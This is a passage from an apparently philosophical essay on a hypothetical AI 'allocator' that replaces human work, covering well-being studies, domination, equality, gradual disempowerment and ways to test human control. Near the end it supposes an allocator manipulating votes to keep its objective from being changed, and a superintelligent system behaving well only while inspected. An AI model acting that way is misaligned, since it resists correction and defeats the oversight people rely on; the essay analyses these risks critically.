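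Jahoda later argued that a job also gives people a structure for the day, regular contact with others, shared purposes, status and activity. But the villagers of Marienthal had lost most of their income as well as their work. Families the researchers classed as apathetic had a little over half the income of those they classed as unbroken. So we can't tell from the study how the villagers would have lived if the factory had closed and their comfortable incomes had continued.

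Hussam and colleagues tried to separate the effects of work from those of income in a randomised trial. They recruited 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal employment. They assigned 33 camp blocks to a control group, 33 to cash and 83 to work. People in the work group recorded what their neighbours were doing four times a day, on about three days a week for eight weeks. The work took around two and a half hours each working day and paid about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. The cash group received the same amount for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and the control group received 50 taka for it.

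Work raised an index of psychological and social well-being by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash raised it by only 0.06, which could easily have been chance. People with work were also 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group, and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. When offered another week's work at the end, about 70% were willing to do it for nothing, and more than half still preferred unpaid work to receiving 200 taka for answering a short survey.

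These results are strong evidence that work can benefit people in ways that money doesn't, but the reason is less clear. The researchers had told people that their records would help charities serve the camps, but found little sign that this purpose explained the gains. Apart from the work itself, the two groups reported spending their time in much the same way, and giving workers a calendar of their shifts made no difference. The clearest clue is that men with work thought themselves more valuable to their families, while men who received only cash thought themselves less valuable. Women in both groups ranked themselves higher.

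Hussam and colleagues suggest that the men's results reflect the expectation that they should provide for their families. If nobody had to be a breadwinner, this harm from idleness might disappear. But the men may also have wanted to matter to the people they loved, and that desire would probably survive. The trial can't separate these two explanations. Its participants were also poor, confined and recently displaced, so their idleness was very different from a life with a garden, a piano and a trip to the bay.

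Retirement is a useful comparison because it changes what society expects of people who are already out of work. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, used German surveys that followed the same people over time and found that unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but became considerably more satisfied when they retired. An earlier version of the study, covering 1984 to 2009, reports that people who went straight from a job into retirement stayed about as satisfied as before. According to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), the unemployed gained about 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale, roughly twice what people gain from getting married.

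Unemployed people feel better when they retire, even though they still have no job. Hetschko and colleagues think this is because nobody expects a retired person to work. Their VoxEU column, *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, adds that satisfaction returned to its level before the last spell of unemployment. The increase was larger for men than for women, which fits their explanation if people expect men more than women to have jobs. Retirement brings other changes, such as an end to unanswered job applications, so changed expectations may not explain all of the gain. Still, the finding suggests that much of the misery of unemployment comes from being out of work when other people think you should have a job.

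An allocator would remove that expectation for everyone, so its citizens would be more like retired people than unemployed ones. But retired people can look back on decades of work and feel that they have done their share. They may also help raise grandchildren whose parents are at work. Their satisfaction therefore doesn't show that people would be equally satisfied if nobody had ever needed them to do anything.

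Trials of unconditional cash show what people do when they need their wages less. OpenResearch, an American non-profit, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. In results published in 2024, those who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and spent more time on leisure. They felt less stressed at first, but after the first year their mental health was no better than the control group's. In a German pilot with results published in 2025, more than 100 people living alone received €1,200 a month for three years. They kept working about 40 hours a week on average, much like the comparison group, and became more satisfied with their lives.

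Neither trial supports the fear that people stop working as soon as they have some money. But three years of payments is too short to make giving up a career safe, and participants may have kept their jobs because they would need them when the payments stopped. Most also never experienced life without work. The trials are better evidence about having extra money in a society that depends on jobs than about living in one that doesn't.

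All this evidence comes from places where most people work or think they ought to. This could make life without work look worse than it would be under an allocator, because people without jobs are often poor and ashamed, and their friends are busy all day. It could also make such a life look better, because people who stop working still live among others who need their help. A trial that gives money or jobs to a few hundred people can't remove both influences, because the allocator would change everyone's circumstances at once. Researchers could learn more from a whole town that stopped needing to work, but even its residents would have grown up expecting to have jobs.

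### Jobs, achievement and being needed

Access to jobs would be a poor criterion, because an allocator could satisfy it by paying people to write reports that nobody reads. That might give them a routine and some colleagues, but it would waste their time, and they would probably know it. The German retirement study also suggests that many people can live well without a job once nobody expects them to have one.

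Access to achievement is a better criterion. To achieve something difficult, people need time, materials, teaching and other people who care about the same thing. Full assignment could fail this criterion because it leaves people plenty of time but no way to ask for the other three. The other variants would do better, as long as people could ask for what they needed or trade for it.

But a person who had all this could still be in the position of the doctor with the robot standing by. People also need some chance to be useful to one another. This could mean that the allocator shouldn't take over things that people would rather have from each other, though it can't mean that strangers should stay poor or ill so that someone can help them. Suppose Ann's father is ill and would rather have her soup than the allocator's, even though the allocator's is better. Ann is then still needed. Under full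 assignment, he would get the allocator's soup anyway. With an override, he could send it back and ask Ann to cook.

This is less help to a man nobody would ask. A factory needs someone to pack boxes, so a job there can make him useful even if his colleagues don't enjoy his company. Under an allocator, being needed would depend much more on being liked. The allocator could teach him to look after people, but it couldn't make them want him there. He might be healthy, comfortable and an excellent violinist, and still have reason to miss being needed at the factory.

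## Who controls the allocator

The man who misses the factory relies on the allocator for his dinner, his flat and his violin strings, and it has always provided them. But nothing described so far would stop the allocator, or whoever instructs it, from withholding them tomorrow. Republican philosophers, whose tradition goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, think he is unfree because they could do this, even if they never do.

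### The kindly master

Republicans often explain their view with the example of a slave who has a kind master. The slave gets no unwelcome orders and can live as he likes, but only while the master allows it. In an interview with Persuasion, the philosopher Philip Pettit says that for the Romans, having a master (a *dominus*) was what made someone unfree. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains that the slave is unfree however much latitude he gets, because he has no legal protection that holds regardless of what others want.

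In 1997 Pettit gave a more exact definition, on which one person dominates another to the extent that she can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices. Power is arbitrary in this sense if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as they see them, even if its holder uses it predictably and kindly. A loving dictator therefore dominates his subjects even if he takes nothing from them. A government that taxes its citizens need not dominate them if it does so under laws they can effectively challenge.

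Emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality* (2019), a blog post about the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's work, explains her distinction between three kinds of freedom. A person has negative freedom if nobody interferes with her, positive freedom if she has plenty of opportunities within reach, and republican freedom if she isn't subject to anyone's arbitrary and unaccountable will. A woman living under assignment with override could have a great deal of negative and positive freedom and still lack republican freedom, if someone could abolish the override at any time without having to answer to her.

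Suppose an allocator has run for 30 years without treating anyone badly. Its record is good evidence of how it will behave, but not of what would happen if it behaved differently. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark in 1970 that if we are lucky, intelligent machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind, and that people in this position have a reason to please whoever has power over them. For example, the woman in the planned day might stop sending back the salmon, even though nobody has ever suffered for doing so.

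An allocator would free people from bosses and landlords, but it would replace many small powers with a single large one. Today a tenant can sometimes escape a bad landlord by finding another, but someone the allocator treated badly might have nowhere else to go.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, doubts that being dominated is always bad. He points out that Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since God could interfere with anyone and nobody could stop him. He then imagines that humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. An AI system that could never act against our interests would not stop the attack, so Luck thinks one that could overrule us, and might stop it, would be better. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone stopping us for the right reasons.

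Luck's example is a good reason not to treat freedom from domination as an absolute requirement. But the people in it are about to commit an atrocity against others, and we already let courts and police prevent such acts under laws that citizens can contest. The example doesn't justify giving an allocator unchecked power over people's homes and food. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

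### Whether a machine can be a master

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans tend to treat domination as a relation between agents. A landslide can cut off a village, but it doesn't dominate the villagers. If the allocator has no will of its own and only calculates what its objective requires, it may seem unable to dominate anyone either.

We could dispute whether the allocator lacks a will. Some philosophers would call a system an agent if we couldn't explain what it does without treating it as having goals and choosing between options, and an allocator might well pass that test. But the objection fails even if the allocator has no will. Suppose a board of nine people sets its objective, and any five of them can change it. They could vote tonight to give less weight to the well-being of anyone who criticises the board. Having that power means they dominate the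 people who depend on the allocator, just as someone who can close a river's sluice gate dominates the farmers downstream.

Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that even seemingly innocent AI systems can dominate people whose basic liberties depend on those systems. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the republican idea of domination to advertising and social media algorithms, which influence people without their noticing and give them little control. An allocator would extend this kind of dependence to food and housing.

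Better calculation would not make this power safe. The economist Daron Acemoglu points out in Project Syndicate that during the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as he could. The famine did not result from a failure to compute the right allocation. The debate about planning without prices concerned whether a planner could know enough, but a planner that did would be more dangerous in the hands of someone like Stalin.

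The founders could make the objective impossible to change, so that nobody could later take over the allocator and use it against others. But Sparrow warns that a machine's fixed idea of our interests might come to differ from our own. For example, if the founders told it to support painting, music and theatre, people who invented a new art 50 years later could never get it to supply the materials. Republicans could disagree about whether the founders would be dominating their descendants after their own deaths. Either way, the descendants would have no control over a system that ran much of their lives.

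### Equality as a relation between people

Suppose the nine board members eat the same dinners and live in the same sort of flats as everyone else. Nobody would prefer the board members' goods to their own, so the distribution passes the envy test and satisfies any rule that requires equal shares. But people still defer to the board members. They stand up when one enters the room, laugh at his jokes and think carefully before disagreeing with him.

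Anderson explains what is wrong with this society in her essay *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). She thinks equality is a relationship in which nobody has to defer to anyone else as a superior, rather than a particular distribution of goods. She was criticising philosophers who thought the aim of equality was to compensate people for bad luck. To show how insulting this could be, she imagines a State Equality Board that sends out cheques with explanatory letters. In one letter, the Board tells recipients how sad it is that they are too ugly and awkward for anyone to want as a friend.

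An allocator could easily do the same to the man from the factory. If it sent him extra concert tickets to make up for the fact that nobody sought his company, his share would be larger than his neighbours' but his standing would be lower. Anderson thinks a just society would instead ensure he had what he needed to take part as an equal, including the ability to help produce things and to act as a citizen of a democracy. If robots did the producing, people's equality would depend more on political participation.

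Two societies could distribute everything equally, including votes, and still differ in how people treat each other. Someone who thinks in terms of shares could reply that the board members have too much of one good, power, and that the allocator should share it out. Giving everyone one vote on the objective would do this and remove much of the problem. But equal votes don't settle whether an official must explain a refusal to the person affected, or can keep her waiting because he dislikes her.

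Critics complain that Pettit's definition is too broad, because a large enough gang of neighbours could always overpower any one person, so nobody would ever be free. Niko Kolodny also challenged Pettit in *The Pecking Order* (2023), partly on the ground that people's real objection is to being someone's inferior. If Kolodny is right, an allocator that nobody controls is less objectionable than one run by the board. People rarely feel socially inferior to a machine, but they would feel inferior to nine neighbours who could cut off their food. On both Pettit's view and Kolodny's, control by a few people is a serious objection to an allocator.

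### When nobody needs your work

Workers can strike, and employers who need them have to take notice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that much of what keeps institutions on people's side depends on this kind of need. Applied to government, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments serve their citizens fairly well at present, though far from perfectly.
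2. This is partly because citizens vote and protest, and partly because governments need them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials.
3. AI systems that do all this work would remove the need.
4. Votes and protests would also become less effective, because a government that doesn't need its citizens loses less by ignoring them.
5. So governments would probably drift away from serving their citizens, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

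They make parallel arguments about culture and about the economy, where wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century. They also argue that people can't count on one of these systems to correct another, since a rich company can influence both laws and public opinion.

Historical evidence suggests that governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Drago and Laine (2025) predict that once AI can do most work, powerful people will lose their incentive to invest in everyone else, much as some resource-rich states neglect their citizens now. A companion essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues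 that besides some people being richer than others, existing powers would become more entrenched, so society would be harder to change.

Suppose a government raises 80 units a year by taxing work, and treats a tenth of its population so badly that they stop working. If they earned average wages, the government loses 8 units of revenue. If robots did all the work, treating those people just as badly would lose it no revenue, and it would save whatever it had been spending on them.

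A fair allocator would not solve this problem by itself. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a government distributes the wealth that AI creates, citizens lose their economic leverage over the government and the government gains leverage over them. Citizens would rely on the state for necessities such as food, while the state would no longer rely on their taxes. Generous shares would make people better off but also give them more to lose by complaining.

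One objection is that people don't always neglect those they gain nothing from. Countries support pensioners and people too disabled to work. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, and political scientists still dispute whether oil itself makes governments less accountable. Drago accepts part of this, telling the Limitless Podcast that the incentives don't guarantee governments will stop caring. But pensioners have votes and working relatives, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. These examples therefore give more hope for societies that secure people's rights before their work loses its value than for those that wait until afterwards.

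In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse. People also form movements, and may react in advance to what they expect, as customers do when they rush to withdraw their money from a bank they think will fail. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues consider opposition, but think AI could help a government predict and stop unrest.

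Jedlička's objection is persuasive about the years before an allocator takes over. A general strike is a real threat while people still do half the work, and the prospect of losing that threat might lead them to strike. The objection applies much less to the period afterwards, when a strike would stop nothing and robots could staff the police.

The allocator's defenders can also point out that Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies heavily on competition. Firms that keep human workers lose to firms that don't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals. A single allocator with a fixed objective and no rivals wouldn't face this pressure. Its citizens' security would depend on the objective and on whoever can change it. If another country had an allocator that spent less on its citizens and more on weapons, the pressure would return.

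### Giving up control in small steps

People might lose control without anyone taking it from them. Pałka thinks a planned economy's success, rather than its failure, could make it authoritarian. People who lost their freedom and their comforts together would fight back, but many might give up a few liberties at a time in return for a more pleasant life. As with the demolitions in New Haven, each step could be reasonable even though nobody would have chosen the total loss.

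Even for one person acting alone, it is doubtful that agreeing to every step amounts to consenting to the result, and these steps also affect other people. Suppose a town of 1,000 households has a food market that needs at least 400 of them as customers. Each household saves two hours a week by letting the allocator shop for it, but would give up five hours a week to keep the market. One household's departure makes almost no difference to the market, so households leave one by one. When the 601st leaves, the market closes. Each household that left has gained two hours a week and lost something worth five, and the other 399 have lost the market without agreeing to any of the steps.

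The 399 are like an outvoted minority, except that no vote was held and they had no chance to argue that the market was worth saving. They also can't reopen it by themselves. So even if most members of a society accepted each convenience, we can't infer that the society consented to the allocator.

Pałka wants people to make the decision deliberately, so he suggests requiring companies to reveal more about how they shape people's choices, limiting manipulative advertising, and slowing the change with stricter data rules or more competition. He admits that some of these measures might only delay the change. Republicans would also care whether a firm or a government ends up in charge, because people can vote out a government but may have only a contract with a firm, which the firm may be able to rewrite.

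Even a deliberate vote gives limited consent. Adults in 2060 can't consent for people born in 2080, and voters who knew little about life under an allocator might change their minds after trying it. A vote would mean more if the allocator's powers lapsed every ten years unless people renewed them. But the town would have to subsidise its market between votes so that there were still shops to return to if people chose not to renew.

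### Whose idea of a good life

A vote on the objective raises another problem, because people disagree about what makes a life good. If 60% of voters think a good life is religious and 40% don't, the majority could instruct the allocator to value prayer highly, and the minority would then get shrines when they wanted theatres.

Rawls tried to avoid such conflicts with his list of means, which he called primary goods because people need them whatever their plans. An allocator following him would supply these goods and let people decide how to use them. Under equal budgets, the religious majority could spend their tokens on shrines and the minority theirs on theatres. Rawls thought free people would always disagree about the good, and that a society shouldn't base its institutions on an idea of the good that many citizens could reasonably reject.

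Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods don't help everyone equally. A large budget is more useful to someone who wants to collect paintings than to someone who wants to live in a village where everybody keeps the Sabbath, because she can't buy her neighbours' observance. Rawls later accepted that any society makes some ways of life easier than others, and claimed only that its institutions should not aim to favour one of them. This is a reasonable defence for a government that leaves most of life alone. It is weaker for an allocator that fills children's days and suggests what they might enjoy, because the allocator helps to form the plans it is supposed to be neutral about.

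Some of the things that stay scarce also can't be allocated neutrally. One group might want to swim in the bay, another might want to leave it to the seals, and a third might hold it sacred. Even an auction would not be neutral, because the third group would think it wrong to sell the bay at all. Somebody has to decide, and any decision will favour one view of what the bay is for.

Raz rejects neutrality altogether. He thinks a government may support worthwhile ways of life as long as people can still choose between them. He also thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. An allocator that followed him could provide plenty of music lessons and no casinos. He may be right about the value of autonomy, but the risk of domination is a separate reason for caution. Someone who captured an allocator with a substantive objective could change what everyone is supposed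 to live for. It would be harder to dictate what people wanted through a system of equal budgets, though whoever captured it could still make them poor. This favours basing personal shares on primary goods and deciding matters such as the bay by open vote, much as Goldstein and Salib leave distribution to democratic governments.

### Testing who is in charge

To find out whether people control the allocator, inspectors would have to see what happens when people try to control it. A long record of good treatment can't show this, because an allocator that people didn't control could treat them just as well.

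| What people should be able to do | What inspectors could try | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Contest a decision | Take 1,000 refusals, picked at random, to judges the allocator doesn't choose | The judges can't get reasons they understand, or can't reverse the decision |
| Leave | Help volunteers settle outside the system with a fair share of land, tools and supplies | They can't live decently, or can't return |
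| Change the objective | Hold a vote on a small change and check later deliveries | Deliveries don't change, or only some people's votes matter |
| Manage without the system | Switch it off in one district for a month every year | People go hungry, or nobody can run the waterworks |

Pettit thinks interference stops being arbitrary when people can effectively challenge it. Sparrow adds that those in power must listen to people and must also lose if they fail to convince them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI decisions might become so complex that people could review them only with the help of more AI systems. An allocator might therefore have to use simpler rules than the best it could find. For example, Ben can check and dispute the claim that Ann got the bay because she had waited longest.

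The right to leave would protect the people who used it, but would do little for those who stayed. A shop that loses customers improves because it needs their money. An allocator doesn't need anyone's money or work, so it would lose nothing if half the population left. Leaving would also become harder as life inside became more comfortable, which is what happened in the richer kibbutzim.

The power to change the allocator's objective may be the hardest for people to keep, because the allocator could have a reason to prevent the change. Suppose its current plans score 90 by its current objective, and the plans it would make under a new objective would score only 70 by the current one. Persuading people to vote against the change is then worth 20 points by the current objective. AI systems can already persuade people better than expert debaters, so the allocator would have to stay out of the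 campaign. People would also need rights that no ordinary vote could remove. Otherwise 60% of them could instruct the allocator to starve the rest, and having a vote would not protect the minority from the majority's power.

All these powers depend on people being able to manage without the system. Sparrow calls citizens' ability to overthrow their government the ultimate check on its power. Suppose a country has food for 30 days and would need 90 to get its farms working by hand. If its citizens voted to switch off the allocator, they would starve before the farms were working, and everyone, including whoever controls the allocator, would know it. With 120 days of food and enough people who knew how to farm, the same vote would be a real threat.

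None of this would work against a superintelligent system that could recognise an inspection and behave well until it was over. Sparrow thinks people could not reliably limit such a system and should reconsider whether to build one. But an allocator might not need to be that intelligent, because running farms and delivering meals is a narrower task than outwitting everyone who tries to stop it. Separate systems could also run food, housing and medicine, so that none controlled everything a person needed.

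Staying able to manage without the allocator would take up some of people's free time. They might have to spend two weeks a year learning to grow food, repair pumps or nurse the sick while robots that could do the work better stood idle. People who depend on the robots for everything can't safely switch them off, so this training would serve a purpose that the robots can't, unlike packing boxes by hand just to have a job. The man from the factory could learn to run the waterworks, and his neighbours would need him to know how, whether or not they liked him.
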